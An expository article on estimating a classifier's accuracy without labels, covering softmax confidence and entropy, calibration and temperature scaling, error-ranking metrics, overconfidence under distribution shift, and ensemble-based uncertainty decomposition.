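# Confidence and entropy scores as proxies for a model's accuracy when labels are missing

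## Judging a model without labels: the task and the basic concepts

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which are the correct classes for those inputs. Developers have labels for the data they use to train and test a model, but once the model is in use, labels often arrive late and sometimes never arrive. Label-free performance estimation means estimating a model's performance without labels. The easiest data to obtain for this are the probabilities the model outputs with each prediction.

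In consumer credit, for example, a lender's model predicts which applicants will repay, but nobody can check the prediction when it is made. In *LendNova* (2026), a study of credit-risk models built on language models, the label for a new credit card takes eighteen months to settle. The customer counts as a default if, within that time, the lender writes off the debt or the customer falls 90 days behind. For loans in the public Lending Club data, the wait is 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), and the default rate varies between 13% and 27% from year to year. A model that predicted repayment for everybody would therefore be 87% accurate in one year and 73% in another, and the lender would learn of the difference long afterwards. Applicants whom the lender turned down never produce a label, so even the labels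 that do arrive give a biased picture, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out.

Labels take longer to arrive in medicine. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the lag for clinical outcomes at months or years and calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". The model's advice may also change the outcome, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out. If a warning leads to treatment and the treatment works, the record shows a patient who never fell ill. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates how delay affects ordinary monitoring. It simulates a mental-health classifier that handles 300 people a day, with an alarm that goes off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) drops more than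 5% below its starting level. The alarm goes off soon after the model begins to degrade if labels are instant, but with realistic delays for mental-health outcomes it never goes off before the simulation ends.

### Softmax, confidence and shift

A neural network classifier first computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that sum to one:

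pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function converts logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, here 0.67, is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or the model's confidence. It requires no label and no extra computation. Other scores, such as the entropy of the softmax output, reflect how widely the probability is spread across all the classes.

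Whether 0.67 can be read as a probability of being right depends on the data. Source data are labelled data like those used in training. Target data are the unlabelled data that the model is applied to in use. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) define three kinds of shift according to which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes, where x is the input and y is its true class.

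- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change, while the relation p(y|x) between input and label stays the same. A model that diagnoses disease from symptoms learns from one unrepresentative group of patients, and doctors then use it on the whole population.
- Label shift: the class frequencies p(y) change, while p(x|y) stays the same. In an epidemic more people have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before.
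- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes, while p(x) stays the same. Fraudsters start to imitate honest customers, so that a transaction which used to be a safe one is now often a fraud.

A real change can combine these types of shift. Covariate shift can be detected in unlabelled data because the inputs change, but pure concept shift, by definition, leaves no trace there. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) add new-class shift, in which the input belongs to none of the model's classes. This matters particularly for image classifiers. A classifier trained on apes and bears gets every meerkat wrong, whatever confidence it assigns.

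### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence can be taken at face value. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this means that for every value p between 0 and 1

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p

so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. From this it follows in one line that average confidence equals accuracy. Accuracy is the overall probability of a correct prediction. Split the predictions by confidence, take the probability of being correct at each level, and average over the levels:

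accuracy = E[ P(correct | confidence) ] = E[ confidence ]

The second equality substitutes the definition of calibration for the inner term. On this basis, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that the average confidence (AC) of a batch is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the model's accuracy, provided that the model is calibrated on that data. The accuracy of any one batch can still differ from the estimate by chance. If 100 independent predictions all have a calibrated confidence of 0.8, the number of correct ones has a standard deviation of 4, so the batch's actual accuracy will often be about four percentage points from the estimate. For 10,000 predictions, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 0.4 points.

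Calibration on source data does not guarantee calibration on target data. Suppose that half of the source inputs with confidence 0.8 are easy cases, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and half are hard cases, which it gets right 70% of the time. The score is calibrated on these inputs, since the average accuracy is 80%. If the target data contain only the hard cases, a confidence of 0.8 goes with an accuracy of 70%. This is covariate shift, since the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

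The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n labelled predictions into bins by confidence, computes the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number nₘ of predictions in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

On any labelled dataset, average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average but add up in the ECE. The gaps cancel completely if, for example, a model has confidence 0.9 on half its inputs and 0.5 on the other half, and gets 70% of each half right. Its ECE is 0.20, which is poor, but its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Calibration is therefore sufficient but not necessary for average confidence to equal accuracy.

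Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins, and many others have done the same. This number is a convention, and the measured ECE depends on it somewhat. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true ECE without assumptions about the data, and they propose a substitute that compares predictions with neighbouring confidence values. Small differences between published ECE figures are therefore not very reliable.

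When a model turns out to be miscalibrated, the standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides all logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the output probabilities. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.51 at T = 2. One chooses T by minimising the average of −log(probability given to the true class) on labelled data that the network did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this problem is convex in 1/T, and therefore easy to solve. They also describe a variant by Clarté and colleagues that picks the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the labelled set, which is a more direct target for estimating accuracy. If the labelled set is so small that the model makes no mistakes on it, the best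 temperature is zero and every confidence becomes 1.

Dividing the logits by T does not change which one is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. This correction works well on data similar to the data used to fit T. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of parameters raised the ECE from 16.53% to 25.49% because it overfitted the small labelled set.

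On shifted data, however, finding the right temperature requires target labels, which are missing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and other geospatial images, with the temperature fitted on clean images. For one model on cloud-corrupted images, scaling left the ECE almost unchanged, at 0.400 before and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models stay much better calibrated under shift than older ones, and that some of them are underconfident. A correction that assumes overconfidence can therefore lower confidence that is already too low.

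### Ranking errors and estimating accuracy

People use confidence scores in two ways. A hospital may want to send doubtful predictions to a doctor, which requires only that wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual values. Or it may want to know whether 90% or 75% of this month's predictions were right. This requires a statistic computed from the whole batch to match the batch's accuracy, but it doesn't require identifying which predictions were wrong.

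Ranking is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for errors. This is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more uncertain score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every error ranks below every correct prediction, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a model's four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error ranks below two of the three correct predictions, so the AUROC is 2/3.

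The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes a model's error rate when one keeps only its most confident predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, and risk is the error rate among them. In the same example, the risk is 0 with one or two predictions kept, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with all four. The AURC is the average of these four risks, about 0.15, and a lower value is better.

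AURC and AUROC can disagree, because AURC also depends on the number of errors. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict stock movements. One is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time but gives 0.6 to its correct predictions and 0.4 to its wrong ones, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6s never loses. AURC, where lower is better, favours the first model (0.05 against about 0.23), while AUROC favours the second (1 against 0.5). Galil and colleagues consider this a drawback of AURC for comparing scores across models of different accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it does depend on the number of errors. Some scoring methods alter the classifier's training, and a method that causes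 extra errors which are easy to spot can raise its AUROC while making the system worse. Both points hold, and the right measure depends on whether the classifier is fixed. If it is, the number of errors is the same for every score, and AUROC can be used to compare how well the scores rank predictions.

Estimation needs a different yardstick. Researchers take a collection of m test sets for which they do have labels, hide the labels from the estimation method, and compare each estimate with the truth:

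MAE = (1/m) Σᵢ |estimated accuracyᵢ − true accuracyᵢ|

This mean absolute error is in percentage points of accuracy. Like ECE, AUROC and AURC, it can only be computed with labels. All four come from tests on labelled benchmarks, and anyone running a model while labels are missing has to hope that the results carry over.

Success at one of these uses implies nothing about success at the other, as two invented models illustrate. A "sorting" model gives a confidence of 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, and is right half the time. A "constant" model gives 0.8 to every input and is right 80% of the time.

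| Measure | Sorting model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 98.5% | 80% |
| Error of average confidence as an estimate | 48.5 points | 0 points |
| AUROC for errors | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The sorting model's confidence scores perfectly separate its errors from its correct predictions, but its average confidence differs from its accuracy by almost 50 percentage points. The constant model is perfectly calibrated and its average confidence equals its accuracy on the batch, but its scores don't help identify the one prediction in five that is wrong.

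AUROC and calibration also diverge in real networks, though less extremely. Among 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Galil and colleagues found that the model with the best AUROC was not always the best calibrated. In the DLA family of networks, the larger and more accurate members had better AUROC but worse ECE, while in the XCiT family the larger members had worse AUROC but better ECE.

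Temperature scaling, which is meant to fix calibration, also improved AUROC for most of these models. This is possible because scaling preserves the order of the classes within each input, but with three or more classes it can change how the inputs rank by confidence. For example, one input might have probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another 0.55, 0.45 and practically zero. The first has the higher confidence, but at T = 2 its confidence drops to 0.46, while the second's drops only to 0.52. This reordering cannot happen with two classes.

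Labelled source data can correct the sorting model's failure but not the constant model's. A few labelled examples would show that every score the sorting model gives above 0.985 belongs to a correct answer, so the share of inputs above that threshold equals the accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) builds on this idea. The threshold stays correct only as long as the shift does not move the scores. The constant model gives every input the same score, so no adjustment of the score will produce a ranking, and a user who wants to find its errors needs some other signal.

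## Maximum softmax probability and softmax entropy: what they measure and why they run too high

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the largest number in the softmax output. Softmax entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. For a model with K classes and output probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the two scores are

MSP = maxₖ pₖ

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where a class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. MSP lies between 1/K, when all classes are equally likely, and 1. Entropy runs the other way, from log K down to 0, so high entropy means high uncertainty. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Here are both scores for three possible outputs of a three-class model:

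| Output | MSP | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.950 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The first output's entropy, for instance, is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367. MSP ranks the third output as the most uncertain and ties the first two. Entropy ranks the second as the most uncertain and the third as only slightly more uncertain than the first.

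If the probabilities are correct, the chance of an error is 1 − MSP, which is 0.4 for the second output and 0.5 for the third. MSP is then the right score for ranking outputs by their chance of error. Entropy instead measures the overall uncertainty about the true class, which could be any of three candidates for the second output but only two for the third. Real softmax probabilities are not exactly correct, so we can only learn which score finds more errors in practice by testing them.

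With two classes, MSP and entropy always rank outputs the same way, so they have the same AUROC. The output is (m, 1 − m), where m is the MSP, and the derivative of the entropy with respect to m is log((1 − m)/m), which is negative whenever m is above 0.5. Entropy therefore falls whenever MSP rises. With more classes, the two rankings can differ. For example, with the thousand classes of ImageNet, an output with an MSP of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67 if one other class has the remaining 0.4, and 3.44 if the other 999 classes share it equally.

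Both scores depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so logits of (8, 8) and (0, 0) both give (0.5, 0.5). *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a classifier for cats and dogs. A photograph of a cat next to a dog may get 0.5 and 0.5 even though the evidence for each animal is strong. A photograph of a cactus may get 0.15 and 0.85, because the two probabilities must sum to one and there is no class for anything else.

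### Why training pushes confidence above accuracy

Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities: pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). Each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

Trained networks often have much larger gaps. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median gap between the top two logits of 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 14.4 on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. These are odds of about 245 to 1 and 1.8 million to 1. The gaps vary a lot between images, and the odds are 2 to 1 or lower for one in ten CIFAR-100 images.

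The gaps get this large because of the loss function. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true class) over the training examples. Overconfidence then develops in three steps.

1. At first the loss falls mostly because the network classifies more of the training examples correctly.
2. Once it gets nearly all of them right, the loss is still above zero, because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1. Doubling all the logits would change no prediction, but it would raise the probability of the true class on every correctly classified example. Training therefore keeps enlarging the logits.
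3. On new data some predictions are wrong, and the larger logits raise the confidence of these predictions too.

Suppose a two-class network gets all of its training examples right but only 90% of new ones, and has the same confidence on every input. Raising that confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the training loss from 0.105 to 0.010. On new data, where 0.9 matches the network's accuracy, the same change raises the loss from 0.325 to 0.470. Training favors the higher confidence because it minimizes only the loss on the training examples.

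Guo and colleagues observed this in a variant of their 110-layer network for CIFAR-100. Late in training, cross-entropy on the test images rose while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest errors will therefore tend to keep an overconfident one.

Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew with the depth and width of a network, though they did not claim to have shown causation. A larger network can fit its training set completely, and so reaches the second step sooner. But Bai and colleagues later showed analytically that having too many parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts.

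Some training techniques limit the size of the logits. One is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the best setting for accuracy. Developers had been using less weight decay over the years because networks could reach high accuracy without it.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the true class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over all classes. With a thousand classes, the loss on an example is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by about 9.1, and a larger gap increases the loss. If the network is right more often than the smoothed targets imply, it will be underconfident.

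### Calibration in older and newer networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared the networks of the day with older designs. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, against 16.53% for the far more accurate 110-layer network. Most of the other image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Gains in accuracy seemed to come with worse calibration.

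Four years later this no longer held as a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Two of the newest families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Unlike earlier image networks, neither relies on convolution, which slides small filters across an image.

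Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. One Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one had 19.4% and 1.0%. But neither size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between families. After temperature scaling, one convolutional network had an ECE of 1.85% whether the first stage of training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most. They also found that, within one family, whether the more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins used to calculate it.

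More recent measurements show both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, is right on 86.2% of ImageNet test images but has an ECE of 9.4%. An older Vision Transformer is right on 81.8% and has an ECE of 3.8%. ConvNeXt is underconfident, so its average confidence is around 77%. Label smoothing and similar techniques are a likely reason for the underconfidence. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, the only model family trained with label smoothing was also the only one that was strongly underconfident.

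Results on ImageNet may not hold in other fields either. On four sets of medical images, *Beyond Overconfidence* found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. Vision-language models can classify images without training on the task, by matching each image to the class names. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model used this way averaged 74.3% accuracy and an ECE of 4.43% over ten benchmarks, but its ECE on satellite images was 9.12%. A model's date and accuracy aren't enough to determine how far off its confidence is, or whether it is too high or too low.

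### Inputs far from the training data

All these figures come from test images that resemble the training images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical result for inputs that are very different. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

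Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The proof runs as follows.

1. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the path αx eventually enters one region that it never leaves.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is α·aₖ + bₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are fixed numbers.
3. Unless two classes tie for the largest aₖ, the lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to α. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and ties then occur only for a negligible set of inputs.
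4. As the lead grows without limit, the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1.

This argument holds whether or not the top class is correct or x resembles anything in the training data. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing aₖ by a constant only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different design, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a training example, has almost uniform output far from the data, so the problem comes from the architecture rather than from classification itself.

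Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Even when they clipped the enlarged noise to that range, more than 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. The theorem may apply more directly to a lender's model, because an applicant's income has no fixed upper limit unless the developer imposes one.

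Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by adding noise images to training and penalising confidence on them. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without reducing accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, however, mean confidence stayed at 0.764.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, replied to the common view that softmax confidence is meaningless on unfamiliar data. If it were, it could not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the AUROC for that task would be 0.5. Published tests report values between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. (This AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more uncertain score than a random familiar one.)

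Their explanation starts from the last layer of the network. This layer receives a list of features z and computes the logit of class k as

zₖ = wₖ · z = |wₖ| |z| cos θₖ

where wₖ is the weight vector of the class and θₖ is the angle between it and the features. Two things happen in trained networks. The weight vectors spread out evenly and have similar lengths, with the training examples of each class clustered around their own vector. This leaves a large low-confidence region between the clusters. And the earlier layers filter out everything that does not help to tell the training classes apart. An unfamiliar image tends to lack the features that pass this filter, so |z| is small, or it has them in an unusual combination, so that no angle is small. With weight vectors of length one, evenly spread, Pearce and colleagues approximate the confidence by

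MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−|z| · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the smallest of the angles. For ten classes, a strong and typical input with |z| = 10 and cos θ = 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.9996. Halving |z| and lowering cos θ to 0.5 brings it down to 0.70.

Pearce and colleagues tested both parts of the explanation. To test the first, they trained small networks on three classes of handwritten digits, either freezing the last layer's weight vectors in various arrangements or letting the network learn them. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but only the networks with evenly spread or learned vectors were good at separating digits from pictures of clothing. To test the second, they fed 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained traces of digits.

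Pearce and colleagues also tested how well these scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained an 18-layer network on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The average AUROC was 0.877 for MSP and 0.884 for entropy. A score based on the density of training examples in the last-layer feature space reached 0.926. Pearce and colleagues attribute the improvement of 0.042 over entropy to two weaknesses of softmax. Some unfamiliar inputs land in high-confidence regions beyond the training data, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, and some familiar inputs get low confidence because their classes overlap.

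They attribute the remaining 0.074 to unfamiliar images that have the same last-layer features as familiar ones, so no score computed from those features can tell the two apart. This split assumes that their density estimate is accurate. Networks pretrained on ImageNet largely avoided the problem, and MSP reached 0.990 with them, although on a different group of datasets.

The stated scope of these results is limited to unfamiliar images from unrelated datasets and familiar data whose classes hardly overlap. The results don't cover calibration or inputs designed to fool the network.

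The calibration gap matters most for estimating accuracy. Hein and colleagues measured a CIFAR-10 network whose mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. The drop let MSP separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, which supports Pearce and colleagues. But house numbers belong to none of the network's classes, so the network's accuracy on those photographs is zero, and mean confidence would overestimate it by 80 percentage points.

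### Confidence and accuracy as corruption grows

Most inputs a model sees in use differ somewhat from its training data without being completely alien to it, as when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. To study such inputs, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five intensities each. The labels stay valid, so accuracy and ECE can be computed on all 80 corrupted versions of each dataset. They also simulated shift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the model predicts clicks, by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

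Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method tested. The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, for an ordinary network and for the same network with temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data.

| Data | Network | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
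| CIFAR-10 | Temperature-scaled | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature-scaled | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ad clicks | Ordinary | 4.1% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Ad clicks | Temperature-scaled | 5.5% | 11.3% | 14.9% |

On the worst quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the ordinary network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 28.8%. Most of this error is overconfidence, so average confidence can be nearly 30 points too high on these sets. Temperature scaling improved calibration on images but worsened it on the advertisements. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, were the best calibrated on images, with an upper-quartile ECE of 11.0% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on ImageNet.

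Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods on a fixed architecture, also found that the methods best calibrated on ordinary test data were usually not the best calibrated under shift. Minderer and colleagues later compared architectures and got more hopeful results. The architectures best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several shifted versions of it. The ECE of Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers still rose with corruption, but more slowly than that of other families, and calibration held up better in larger models than in smaller ones.

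For the underconfident models in *Beyond Overconfidence*, the ECE fell as corruption grew. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, it was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the original, whereas for older models it was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. The improvement is less impressive than it appears, because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in the underconfident models too. Their confidence starts out below their accuracy, so at first the two move closer together. Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect and noted that it disappears once temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence. For one of the models, EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 3.4 points at the highest level of corruption.

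Researchers are still working on training methods that keep calibration steady under corruption. The method proposed in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower ECE than most competitors at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger outside the standard benchmarks. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial photographs with simulated cloud. On two of the datasets, the average ECE of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose from 2.3% under clear skies to 44% under fairly heavy cloud. For networks pretrained on everyday photographs, it rose from 2.4% to 25%. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would have accepted nearly all of the predictions.

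## Predictive entropy and mutual information from several predictions

A single network's softmax output does not show how other networks would classify the same input. Two networks with the same training data and accuracy can give different answers for a particular photograph. Such disagreement may indicate an error, and measuring it requires several predictions for the same input.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

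A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, usually with the same architecture and data. Each network starts from different random weights, so training produces different networks. The ensemble averages their softmax outputs and predicts the class with the highest average.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout sets a random share of the network's activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) to zero at each training step. Developers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same input through the network several times. Each pass zeroes different activations, so the outputs differ.

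An ensemble of M members takes M times as much compute to train and run as one network, and M times as much storage. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that most deep ensembles have only five to ten members for this reason. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one round of training, but each prediction still takes M passes. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) used 50 passes for dropout and ten members for ensembles. A shallow ensemble is a compromise that needs less compute and storage because its members share most of the network and each has its own output layer.

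Averaging never raises confidence above the members' average confidence, and it lowers it whenever the members favour different classes. So if the ensemble is at least as accurate as its average member, averaging lowers average confidence relative to accuracy. This helps when the networks are overconfident, which fits the good calibration of ensembles in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but it makes underconfidence worse.

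### Splitting predictive entropy into two parts

Let pₘₖ be the probability that member m gives to class k. For Monte Carlo dropout, each pass counts as a member. The averaged output is

p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ

and its entropy is the predictive entropy:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

The expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). Mutual information is the difference:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

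A short calculation shows what this difference measures. Replace the first p̄ₖ in the predictive entropy by its definition as an average:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ

Subtracting the expected entropy then gives

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of member m's output from the averaged output, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the average of this divergence over the members, so it is zero only if all the members have the same output. It can't exceed the logarithm of M or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller.

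The term "mutual information" comes from information theory. If we pick a member at random and draw a class from its output, mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning which member we picked.

Three cases with two members and two classes show how the scores behave (entropies in nats):

| Members' outputs | MSP of the average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
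|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same MSP and predictive entropy, but the entropy is all expected entropy when both members are undecided and mostly mutual information when two confident members contradict each other. If the true class in the last row is the second one, both members are wrong, but every score is the same as for a correct and confident prediction. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members share, and members trained on the same data can easily share one.

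### Reading the parts as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual interpretation treats the members as a sample of the networks that are plausible given the training data. If we knew which network was right, the only remaining uncertainty would be the entropy of its output. Expected entropy therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data. The members disagree because the training data do not determine which network is right, so mutual information, which measures this disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. More data should reduce it. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Depeweg and colleagues formalised this split in 2018 and Smith and Gal popularised it that same year.

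De Jong and colleagues illustrate why the distinction could be useful. If a photograph clearly shows an object that was absent from the model's training data, a person may well recognise it, so the system should ask one. If something hides the object, a person can't recognise it either, and another picture is needed. A single uncertainty score would be high in both cases, so it couldn't be used to choose between asking a person and taking another picture.

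### Objections to the split

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that the two parts measure what they are named for. They consider a two-class classifier and every possible distribution over the probability of the first class, each of which amounts to an ensemble with infinitely many members.

Wimmer and colleagues' best-known objection concerns complete ignorance. A common way to represent complete ignorance of the probability is to spread the members' outputs evenly from 0 to 1. Epistemic uncertainty ought to be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits (0.19 nats). Expected entropy makes up the other 0.72 bits, so most of the uncertainty counts as inherent in the data. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. Yet this ensemble represents more knowledge, since it rules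 out every probability except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

Another objection is that mutual information depends on where the members' outputs lie as well as how far apart they are. Two members that give the first class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats. For 0.75 and 0.95 it is 0.042 nats, although the gap is the same. This may not be a defect, because moving from 0.75 to 0.95 cuts the predicted probability of the other class from 25% to 5%, which is arguably a bigger difference than the one between 40% and 60%.

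Mutual information must increase when the members' outputs spread out around an unchanged mean. It is the predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy. Predictive entropy depends only on the mean, so it stays the same, while the average entropy falls because entropy is a concave function. Wimmer and colleagues wrongly claim that mutual information need not increase in this case, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. The example that Wimmer and colleagues give also changes the mean, from 0.7 to 0.5.

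The objection to adding the two parts together is more serious. With infinitely many members, predictive entropy and mutual information have the same maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes. Before a model has seen any data, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at that maximum. Aleatoric uncertainty, as the difference, would then have to be zero, even if the outcome is as random as a coin toss. Likewise, mutual information has to be zero where expected entropy is at its maximum, so an object that is both unfamiliar and invisible can't get the highest score for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

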